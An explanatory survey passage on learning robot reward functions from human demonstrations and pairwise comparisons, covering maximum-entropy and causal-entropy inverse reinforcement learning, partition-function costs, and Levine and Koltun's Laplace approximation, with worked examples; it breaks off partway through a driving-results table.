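# Learning rewards from demonstrations and comparisons in continuous, high-dimensional control

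## Rewards, trajectories and the two kinds of human data

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that uses what people do, or what they judge to be good, to infer the goal a robot or simulated body should pursue. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most physical tasks have no such rule. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) wrote a reward by hand for placing a plate in a dish rack, and the robot learned a fast, rough motion and cracked one of the plates. People can supply what the hand-written reward lacked by doing the task themselves or by watching attempts at it and picking the better one.

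### States, actions and trajectories

At each time step a robot is in a state s, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities, and takes an action a, another list of numbers. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state s′ from the current state and action. A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. One run lasts T steps, the horizon, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, τ. Its probability is a product, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

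p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

The dynamics supply one factor at every step and the policy supplies the other. Training can change only the policy.

A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, c = −r, instead. Many authors also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Finding a good policy for a known reward is the forward problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that accounts for demonstrated behaviour.

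The plate-handling robot illustrates the sizes involved. Finn and colleagues used one seven-jointed arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Each action was seven torques, one twisting force per joint, and the controller chose a new action 20 times a second, so five seconds of motion took 100 steps and 700 action numbers. The state in the dish task had 32 numbers: seven joint angles, the positions of three points on the gripper, and the velocities of all of these.

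A chess program can list its legal moves and score each one, but torques can't be listed this way because they can take any value in a range. Allowing only a few values makes the list finite, but it is still long. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) shows that even with the coarsest useful choice, full torque in either direction or none, seven joints give 3⁷ = 2,187 actions per step. Over 100 steps that makes about 10³³⁴ possible action sequences, and ten levels per joint would mean ten million actions at every step. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) handled 38 action dimensions by splitting the value of an action into separate terms for its dimensions and refining the grid of allowed values during training. This reduces the computation needed to pick a good action, but not the number of possible trajectories.

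Continuous variables also make the forward problem hard in principle. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite a worst-case lower bound on the arithmetic any algorithm needs to solve such a problem to within an error ε. The bound grows like 1/ε raised to a power equal to twice the number of state variables plus the number of action variables. For an arm with seven angles and seven velocities as its state, and seven action variables, that power is 35, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 34 billion. Real arms are much easier to control than the worst case, and Lillicrap and colleagues solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same algorithm and settings. Still, nobody gets an exact solution for a machine like this, so a method that repeatedly needs one is impractical.

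### Demonstrations and comparisons

Finn and colleagues collected demonstrations for the PR2 by taking hold of its arm and moving it through each task. They recorded twenty for the dish rack, spread over nine positions, and thirty for pouring almonds from one cup into another. Other demonstrations take almost no extra effort to collect, because people produce them anyway. Gleave and Toyer give the example of carmakers, who can record their customers' driving. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. However, drivers choose routes from a finite set of roads, so this result is little evidence of how well IRL works when the actions are continuous torques.

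Comparing trajectories demands less of a person than demonstrating one. In a preference query, the person sees two trajectories, or two short segments of them, and chooses the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They did not have to be able to perform the motion themselves. This matters most for robots with what the paper calls "very non-human morphology", since almost anyone can see which of two many-legged gaits is stumbling, even though nobody can demonstrate such a gait with their own body.

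Demonstrations suit tasks that a person can perform, either with the robot's own body or in a way that transfers to it. If a person can only recognise when the task is done well, comparisons are a better fit. Comparisons require a supply of attempts, the early ones are mostly flailing, and a person has to judge hundreds or thousands of pairs. Gleave and Toyer count this higher mental workload against comparisons, but they also note that a demonstration covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, whereas comparisons can cover states that a competent person would never enter, such as a plate tipping out of the gripper.

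### Why infer a reward and not copy the behaviour

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which skips the reward and trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. The classic argument for learning a reward instead comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced IRL. It calls the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line also quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains the claim about transfer: a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward still describes the task.

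In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 on the damaged one. A new policy, trained on the damaged body with the learned reward, scored 130.3 and crawled forward on the hind legs. Training with the true reward gave 315.5, while training with rewards learned by an earlier algorithm gave scores below −43.

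Copying has a further weakness that is specific to continuous actions. A slightly wrong policy drifts into states slightly unlike those in the data, where it makes larger errors and drifts further. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge dies away quickly. With discrete actions the error grows at most polynomially, because a learner can match a discrete choice exactly most of the time but will always miss a real number by some amount. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations give too little information to tell apart. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but not the other, so a learner that imitates closely will destabilise one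 of the two. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending no control signal led to less final error than every policy learned by imitation.

This argument for rewards is weaker than it looks. The theorem also covers IRL when the learner gets no further contact with the environment, so a learned reward helps only if the learner can practice with it in the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that imitation improves considerably when the policy commits to several actions at a time or when a diffusion model, a generative network that can represent complicated distributions, produces the actions. Both techniques are now common in robotics, where plain imitation remains very popular.

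A last argument is that the reward may be easier to learn than the policy. "The plate ends upright in the slot and touches it gently" is a much shorter description than a list of 700 torques. The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why training against a reward model learned from human preferences works better than fitting the policy to those preferences directly, even though the extra step can only lose information. Of the explanations they tested on a text-summarising task, the one that held up best was that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, so a good checker can be learned from less data. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that this also applies to controlling arms and legs.

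### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any demonstration whatever. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this. The zero reward is easy to rule out by assumption. A subtler family of alternatives is not. Take any function Φ of the state, which researchers call a potential, and define

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

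Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. The case γ = 1 shows why. The extra terms along a trajectory sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each Φ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the next step. If the potential is zero when the run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started and not on its actions.

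Suppose the plate starts 40 cm from its slot and Φ is minus the distance in centimetres. The shaped reward then adds one point for every centimetre the plate moves closer, subtracts one for every centimetre it moves away, and at the end adds one for every centimetre still remaining. Every motion, good or bad, therefore earns exactly 40 extra points. Without the subtraction for moving away, a robot could earn points forever by moving the plate back and forth. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any change to the reward other than this kind of shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can spoil the optimal policy under some dynamics.

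More demonstrations will not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that shaping does not change the likelihood of the demonstrations when the demonstrator chooses with some randomness. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, and shows that with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in regions the demonstrator never visits.

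In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Shaping meets this condition while the dynamics stay the same, but may not once they change. A learned reward that depends only on s and a has to absorb the term γΦ(s′) by assuming which s′ follows from a, and that assumption can become wrong when, for example, a leg stops working. Fu and colleagues showed this in a toy environment with 16 states and four actions. A reward that could depend only on the state matched the true one, while one that could also depend on the action included shaping and, under new dynamics, produced behaviour only marginally better than random.

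Comparisons and demonstrations leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. Shaping adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a clip's total reward, so comparing two clips that begin or end in different places can reveal a potential that no demonstration would. Comparing whole runs from a common start would not reveal it, since the extra amount is the same for both. Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot detect a constant added to every step, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have mean zero.

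### Entropy, divergence and the logistic function

Three mathematical ideas recur in work on both kinds of data. The first is entropy, the average of −log p over a distribution's outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has 0. For continuous quantities such as torques, an integral replaces the sum and the result can be negative, so only differences in entropy mean much. IRL methods often assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. Gleave and Toyer explain that a clumsy movement can then be treated as a random slip, whereas it would be impossible if the demonstrator were modelled as a perfect expert.

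The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average of log p − log q over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the order matters. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands on the same side 90 per cent of the time is 0.74 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.53 bits. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the data to the model, and Swamy and colleagues build their analysis on this fact.

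The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.993 at 5. In preference learning, the Bradley–Terry model applies this function to the difference in total reward between two clips to get the probability that a person prefers the first. Either choice is equally likely when the clips are equally good, and the better clip is almost certain to be chosen when it is far better.

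### An expensive likelihood and a one-bit answer

Learning from demonstrations by maximum likelihood requires the probability of each demonstration under a candidate reward. In the maximum-entropy model, that probability is the exponential of the trajectory's total reward divided by the partition function Z, which is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory. In a small discrete world, dynamic programming computes Z exactly. For the seven-joint arm, Z is an integral over 700 torques, even when the dynamics are known and deterministic. On the three-level grid, a computer that scored 10¹⁸ action sequences a second would need about 10³¹⁶ seconds to score them all. Z also changes with the reward, so a learning algorithm has to recompute it, or at least re-estimate it, after every update. Finn and colleagues call Z the main computational challenge of the approach.

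Comparisons avoid the integral, because Z is the same for both options and cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidate rewards. The cost function that Finn and colleagues trained for a simulated peg-insertion task had about 16,000 adjustable numbers. Many settings of those numbers produce nearly the same reward, so a learner does not need one bit per number, but a few hundred answers still give it little information for choosing a reward. Most answers also carry less than one bit. An answer that the learner could already predict with 90 per cent confidence yields at most 0.47 bits, and one it could predict with certainty yields none.

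## 2008–2010: the maximum-entropy model and the limits of exact calculation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the maximum-entropy model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from GPS records of their trips. The records were noisy and the drivers imperfect, so no reward was likely to make every recorded route optimal. The model therefore had to give every route a probability, including the poor ones.

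### From average features to a probability for each trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues described each trajectory τ by a list of features f(τ). For a taxi trip, these were 22 totals, such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(τ) = θᵀf(τ), with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that, under this assumption, a learner whose average features equal the demonstrator's also earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the true reward.

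However, many kinds of behaviour have the same averages. If drivers cover four miles of interstate per trip on average, a learner can match them by always driving four miles, or by tossing a coin between none and eight. Ziebart and colleagues chose among these by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Of all the distributions that match the observed averages f̃, it selects the most unpredictable one, because any other would express a preference that the averages do not require. The problem is then to

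maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ to the features and λ to the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero. This gives −log P(τ) − 1 + θᵀf(τ) + λ = 0. The log-probability of a trajectory is therefore θᵀf(τ) plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add to one:

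P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multipliers on the features are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The formula assumes deterministic dynamics. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same assumption and writes Z as an integral.

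Suppose a gripper moves twice, each time left or right. A first move to the right earns 1. A second move to the left earns 2 if the first was also to the left. All other moves earn nothing.

| First move | Second move | r(τ) | exp(r(τ)) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| left | right | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| right | left | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| right | right | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

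Here Z is the sum of the fourth column, 13.83.

The maximum-entropy model divides probability among whole trajectories, which avoids a fault in some earlier models that scored each action by the best reward still obtainable after it. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The earlier models split the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate road gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each road a third.

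### Fitting the reward, and why Z has to stay

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = θᵀf̃ − log Z(θ)

The first term has gradient f̃. The gradient of log Z is (1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θᵀf(τ)), which is the same as Σ P(τ) f(τ), the average features under the model. Therefore

∇L = f̃ − E[f(τ)]

If demonstrators drive more interstate miles than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The gradient is zero when the averages match, so the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy the original constraint. With deterministic dynamics and a linear reward, L has no false peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. Gleave and Toyer show that the same rule works for a reward computed by a neural network, with the gradient of the reward in place of the features. The entropy argument no longer justifies the model in that case, but they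 observe that the model still seems to work well in practice.

In the gripper example, suppose people move left twice in eight runs out of ten, and the learner can adjust only w, the reward for the second left move. At w = 2 the model predicts 53 per cent, so the gradient is 0.80 − 0.53 = 0.27 and the learner raises w. It stops at about w = 3.25, where the prediction reaches 80 per cent. Without Z, the gradient would be 0.80 at every value of w, and the learner would keep raising w forever. Z cancels when a person compares two trajectories under the same reward, but here the learner compares different values of w, each of which gives a different Z.

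### Computing Z backwards

Listing every trajectory is hopeless for long horizons, but in a small discrete world there is no need to. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of continuing from state s. At the last step it is the sum of exp(r(s, a)) over the actions. At earlier steps, with s′ the state that follows,

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′)

In the example, Z = e² + e⁰ = 8.39 after a first move to the left, and Z = e⁰ + e⁰ = 2 after a first move to the right. At the start, Z = e⁰ × 8.39 + e¹ × 2 = 13.83, the same as the sum over the four trajectories. The recursion also gives the policy, since each action's probability is its share of the sum. The first move is to the left with probability 8.39/13.83, or 61 per cent, and the second is then to the left with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88 per cent. Their product is the 53 per cent in the table. A second pass, forwards from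 the start, uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state, and these frequencies give the average features for the gradient.

Most later work uses logarithms. The soft value of a state is V(s) = log Z(s), and the soft Q-function is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). The recursion then becomes V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These functions are called "soft" because the log of the summed exponentials is a smooth approximation to the maximum. After a first move to the left, the best remaining reward is 2 and the soft value is 2.13.

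The recursion saves no work in this example because no two of the four trajectories pass through the same later state. When trajectories do meet, the recursion sums everything beyond the meeting point only once. With ten states, two actions and 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ action sequences, but the recursion adds only 10 × 2 × 100 = 2,000 terms. In general, it adds T × |S| × |A| terms, where T is the number of steps, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If the dynamics are random and any state can follow any other, each action also requires a sum over next states, so each step takes the |A| × |S|² operations that Rawat and Rust count.

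With an unlimited horizon, the sum can also diverge, even when every step has a negative reward. If two actions each return the robot to the same state with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ ways to spend n steps. Each contributes e^(−n/2) to the sum, so their combined contribution grows by 21 per cent with each additional step.

The Pittsburgh map had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns between them as actions (about three per state). One sweep over it takes under a million terms, but Ziebart and colleagues still summed over only a smaller class of reasonably good routes to save time. On 7,403 test trips, their model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best rival method. The gain over other learned rewards was therefore small, though statistically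 significant.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found that the published algorithm computes the state visits only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most software available online used the same approximation. Their exact version learned better rewards, and the computation it needed still grew only in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration.

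### Random dynamics and the risky shortcut

The outcome of an action may be predictable, as when a driver makes a turn, or uncertain, as when a robot grips a plate that may slip. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues accounted for uncertain outcomes by multiplying exp(r(τ)) by the probability of each transition in the trajectory. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

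An example from Gleave and Toyer shows how it fails. A robot can take a safe path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a crash with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe trajectory has weight e¹ = 2.72, the successful shortcut has weight 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, and the crash has almost zero weight. The model therefore predicts that the robot takes the shortcut in a third of runs and almost never crashes. No policy can behave this way, because half of all shortcuts end in a crash.

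A larger penalty for crashing does not help, because the weight of the crash is already close to zero. If demonstrators always take the safe path, the learner can fit this behavior only by lowering the reward for the shortcut itself or for arriving successfully by it. Such a reward would mislead a robot with a better grip, for which the shortcut is safe.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the fault to the quantity being maximised. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the dynamics, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the robot's own choices, given what it has seen so far:

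H = E[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising this under the same feature constraints leaves the formulas for V and π as they were and changes the soft Q-function to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The older model uses log E[exp V(s′)] instead of E[V(s′)]. The log expression is never smaller than the plain average, and it depends mostly on the good outcomes. It gives the shortcut a value of 1 − log 2 = 0.31, as though the robot could guarantee a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty of 0.69 points. With the plain average, the shortcut's value is −49.5, and the probability of taking it falls to about 10⁻²².

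Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two models on a simulated chase, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves often failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better. When the dynamics are deterministic, the average has only one term, so the two models are identical.

Snoswell and colleagues gave the older formula a firmer derivation by showing that, of all the distributions that match the features, it gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the dynamics. The problem with the shortcut remains, because this distribution may be one that no policy can produce.

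### The seven-joint arm

To use the recursion on the PR2 arm, a programmer would first have to divide its continuous variables into bins. Ten bins for each of seven angles and seven velocities give 10¹⁴ states. Ten bins for each of seven torques give 10⁷ actions in every state, so the recursion would sum over 10²¹ state–action pairs at each step. A computer handling 10¹⁸ pairs a second would need 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, for 100 steps. This is far faster than listing every action sequence, which would take 10³¹⁶ seconds on an even coarser grid, but it gives Z for only one candidate reward.

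Ten bins per dimension are also too few. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each bin covers 18 degrees, but a joint moving at 90 degrees a second turns only 4.5 degrees between decisions, so on the grid it would often appear not to move. Using 100 bins would give 10⁴² pairs per step. If the dynamics are random and any state can follow any other, even the ten-bin grid needs 10³⁵ operations per step, which would take the same computer about three billion years.

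The integral over actions accounts for surprisingly little of this. At a single state where the learner already knows the value of every possible next state, it has to compute

V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da

over seven torques. On the grid this is a sum of ten million terms, which an ordinary computer can manage quickly. The action integral becomes a serious obstacle in its own right for bodies with many more actuators. With 38 action dimensions, the grid has 10³⁸ points at every state.

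The arm is difficult mainly because it has so many states. Even with only two possible actions, it would have 2 × 10¹⁴ state-action pairs per step. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about economic models with few actions, where most of the computation goes into averaging over next states and interpolating values between grid points. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) explain why the states matter even though the demonstrations visit few of them. Z includes every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, so computing it requires the complete policy, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

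Both calculations also assume that the learner knows which state follows each action. The taxi researchers could read this from a map, but the motion of a plate scraping against a rack depends on friction and the exact point of contact. The robot would have to learn the results by trial, and at 20 actions a second it would need more than a trillion years to try each of the 10²¹ state-action pairs once.

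Theorists still treat the continuous case as a separate problem. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which studies large populations of interacting agents, proves that gradient descent converges quickly to the right reward weights when the sets of states and actions are finite. It leaves continuous spaces to future work because the proof relies on a finite-dimensional expression for log Z that is not available there.

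### The linear-quadratic exception

The integral has an exact answer in one important class of continuous problems, where the dynamics are linear (s′ = As + Ba plus Gaussian noise) and the reward is quadratic in the states and actions. Control engineers have long used this combination, the linear-quadratic regulator, to keep machines near a target.

A one-dimensional case shows why it works. A cart at position s makes one move a and ends at s + a. The move costs a² and the final position costs (s + a)². Completing the square gives

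Q(s, a) = −a² − (s + a)² = −2(a + s/2)² − s²/2

As a function of a, exp Q is a Gaussian curve, and its integral is √(π/2) × exp(−s²/2). The soft value is therefore −s²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic again, so the same calculation works for every earlier step. The policy is also Gaussian, with a variance of 1/4, and on average it moves the cart halfway to the target.

With d action dimensions the general formula is

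∫ exp(−½aᵀHa + bᵀa) da = (2π)^(d/2) |H|^(−1/2) exp(½bᵀH⁻¹b)

where |H| is the determinant of the d × d matrix H, and every direction of action must eventually become costly, or the integral is infinite. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, not exponentially. For the arm's 14 state and seven action variables, 100 steps take on the order of a million operations.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested this case on a simulated helicopter with linearised dynamics. They produced five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. An earlier method performed poorly because it looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, and no such cost existed. The controller they optimised for the maximum-entropy cost was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The mathematics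 guarantees that it will be at least as good when the true cost is quadratic.

In 2015, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart applied the same equations to hand movements in 120 depth-camera videos to predict what a person was reaching for (*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*). They described the hand by its position, velocity and acceleration and treated velocity as the action, which makes the dynamics linear. They accepted that many tasks do not fit these assumptions, but argued that a robot working beside a person needs the fast calculation they allow.

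These assumptions suit a hand moving through free air. They fit less well when the hand touches something, because contact makes the dynamics change abruptly. A quadratic reward also has at most one peak, so it cannot represent a rack with several good slots for a plate. Fitting a separate quadratic around each demonstration does not solve this by itself because, as Levine and Koltun point out, a quadratic learned along one path gives little information about the reward in other states. They add that researchers had therefore used these methods only on tasks that already met the assumptions.

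### Each update contains a forward problem

The gradient f̃ − E[f(τ)] has two terms. The first is the feature average over the demonstrations, which the learner computes once. The second is the feature average over the model's trajectories under the current reward, and computing it requires solving the forward problem with an entropy bonus.

With deterministic dynamics, log Z is the highest value of expected reward plus entropy that any policy can reach. In the gripper example, the model's expected reward is 1.4621 and its entropy, in natural logarithms, is 1.1644, for a total of 2.6265, or log 13.83. A policy that always moved left twice would earn a higher reward, 2, but would have no entropy. Computing Z is thus equivalent to finding the best policy for this combined objective, which is why Gleave and Toyer call it intractable in large continuous problems.

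An exact learner therefore works in two nested loops. The inner loop solves for the policy under the current reward and measures its average features. The outer loop adjusts the reward weights slightly to bring those averages closer to the demonstrator's, which makes the policy out of date. On the ten-bin arm, 100 updates at 28 hours each would take almost four months. If the learner stops the inner loop early, it compares the demonstrations with behaviour that the current reward does not imply, and may change the reward when the fault is in the policy.

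Better computers and algorithms have sped up the inner loop but haven't removed it. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) still cites the nested loops as a source of unstable training and heavy computation, particularly in continuous or high-dimensional spaces. From 2011, researchers tried to avoid solving the whole forward problem by approximating the distribution near each demonstration with a Gaussian or by estimating Z from sampled trajectories.

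## 2011–2013: local approximation and sampling from a fixed distribution

A competent demonstrator's trajectory should lie at or near a peak of the total reward, so in 2012 Levine and Koltun studied only the shape of that peak. In 2011, two other groups had kept the integral over all trajectories but estimated it from a limited number of samples.

### A Gaussian around the demonstration

When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the actions determine everything that happens. The total reward is then a function r(u) of one long list u, which contains every action of the run. For the seven-joint arm this list has n = 700 numbers. Close to the demonstrated actions, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

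r(u + δ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where δ is a small change to the actions. The gradient g holds the slope of the total reward in each of the 700 directions, and the Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The exponential of this quadratic is a Gaussian curve, so the formula from the linear-quadratic case gives its integral:

Z ≈ exp(r(u)) × (2π)^(n/2) |−H|^(−1/2) exp(−½gᵀH⁻¹g)

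Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The likelihood of the demonstration is exp(r(u)) divided by Z, so the height of the peak cancels and only its shape remains:

L = ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π

On a peak, the reward curves downwards in every direction. The first term is then zero at the top and becomes more negative as the slope at the demonstration increases. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Maximising L therefore favours rewards that place the demonstration near the top of a sharp peak.

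Suppose a run consists of one action, the reward is r(u) = −θ(u − 1)², and the demonstrator chose u = 1.2. Then g = −0.4θ and H = −2θ, which gives

L(θ) = −0.04θ + ½ log θ − ½ log π

The derivative, −0.04 + 1/(2θ), is zero at θ = 12.5. Under this reward, the model's actions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the demonstration is one standard deviation from the peak. A demonstration at 1.1 would give θ = 50, and one at exactly 1 would send θ to infinity, so a learner needs several demonstrations or a penalty on large weights. The answer of 12.5 is exact because the reward is quadratic; L is only an approximation for rewards of any other shape.

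A candidate reward may also put the demonstration in a valley, where the Gaussian integral is infinite and L is undefined. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial term to the reward that curves downwards equally in all directions. They double its weight until every demonstration sits on a peak, then gradually reduce it to zero while fitting the real reward.

### From cubic to linear cost

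Most of the computation goes into H⁻¹g, which takes on the order of n³ operations. For the arm, that is 343 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The recursion on the ten-bin grid needed 10²¹ terms for a single time step. Cubic growth is still a problem for long trajectories, because one ten times as long takes a thousand times as many operations.

Levine and Koltun therefore derived an algorithm whose computing time grows only linearly with the length of the trajectory. An action affects the reward at its own step directly and the rewards at later steps through the states it leads to. The algorithm carries this indirect effect along the trajectory using the derivatives of the dynamics at each step with respect to the state and the action. One sweep from the last step to the first gives g. Two more sweeps, one in each direction, give H⁻¹g and the determinant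 of H without constructing the full matrix.

To make this possible, they drop the second derivatives of the states with respect to the actions, which could link every action to every other. This amounts to treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration. In their tests, results were similar with and without this simplification.

The equations are now almost those of the linear-quadratic regulator, but the learned reward does not have to be quadratic. It is a weighted sum of features defined at every state, such as the distance to a goal, and the quadratic approximation is used only to score the weights. The learned reward therefore extends to states far from any demonstration, unlike a quadratic fitted to one path. A second version replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve fitted through a set of points, for cases where no weighted sum of the features matches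 the true reward.

The scaling test used a simulated arm that moves in a plane. Each link adds an angle and a velocity to the state, so a two-link arm has four state dimensions and a four-link arm has eight. The original maximum-entropy method, run on a grid, could not handle more than two links. Another rival method divided the actions into bins, so its running time grew exponentially with the number of links. The running time of the Laplace methods rose gently, and the quality of the learned rewards hardly changed. However, the reward was easy to represent. It had one peak surrounded by four pits, and the learner received a grid of 25 bell-shaped features that could reproduce it. When the learner received only the coordinates of the hand on a two-link arm, only the Gaussian-process version succeeded.

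### Good turns on a bad route

Levine and Koltun's likelihood requires a demonstrated trajectory to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a needlessly long route, so the trajectory is locally but not globally optimal. Local optimality may be much easier for a person to achieve with a complicated machine.

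They checked this on a simple navigation task in the plane, using either globally optimal example paths or locally optimal ones, which they improved from a random start until no small change helped. To score a learned reward, they found the best paths under it from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost. They repeated each test eight times. Both Laplace versions converged to the correct policy from either kind of example. The original maximum-entropy method did not converge on the locally optimal examples, however many it received, because it treated the detours in them as evidence about the reward.

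The same property discards information when the demonstrator did consider the alternatives. Suppose a dish rack has two slots and the demonstrator always uses the left one. Under one candidate reward, the right slot is worth five points more, with a peak of the same shape. The exact model predicts that a person with this reward would use the right slot e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often as the left, so every plate in the left slot is strong evidence against that reward. The Laplace likelihood is the same whether or not the right slot exists, because a distant peak changes neither the slope nor the curvature at the demonstration. A robot that later searched the whole rack for the highest reward could therefore put the plates in the wrong slot. Levine and Koltun acknowledge this loss and note that methods that assume global optimality learn more from each example when the assumption is true.

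Their last experiment used human demonstrations in a driving simulator with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. From sixteen 13-second examples, they learned rewards for an aggressive driver who cut in front of other cars, an evasive one who kept clear of them, and a tailgater. They then compared paths generated from the learned rewards with held-out human driving. The last two columns give the seconds spent within two car-lengths of another car.

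| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Behind another car (s) | In front of another car (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
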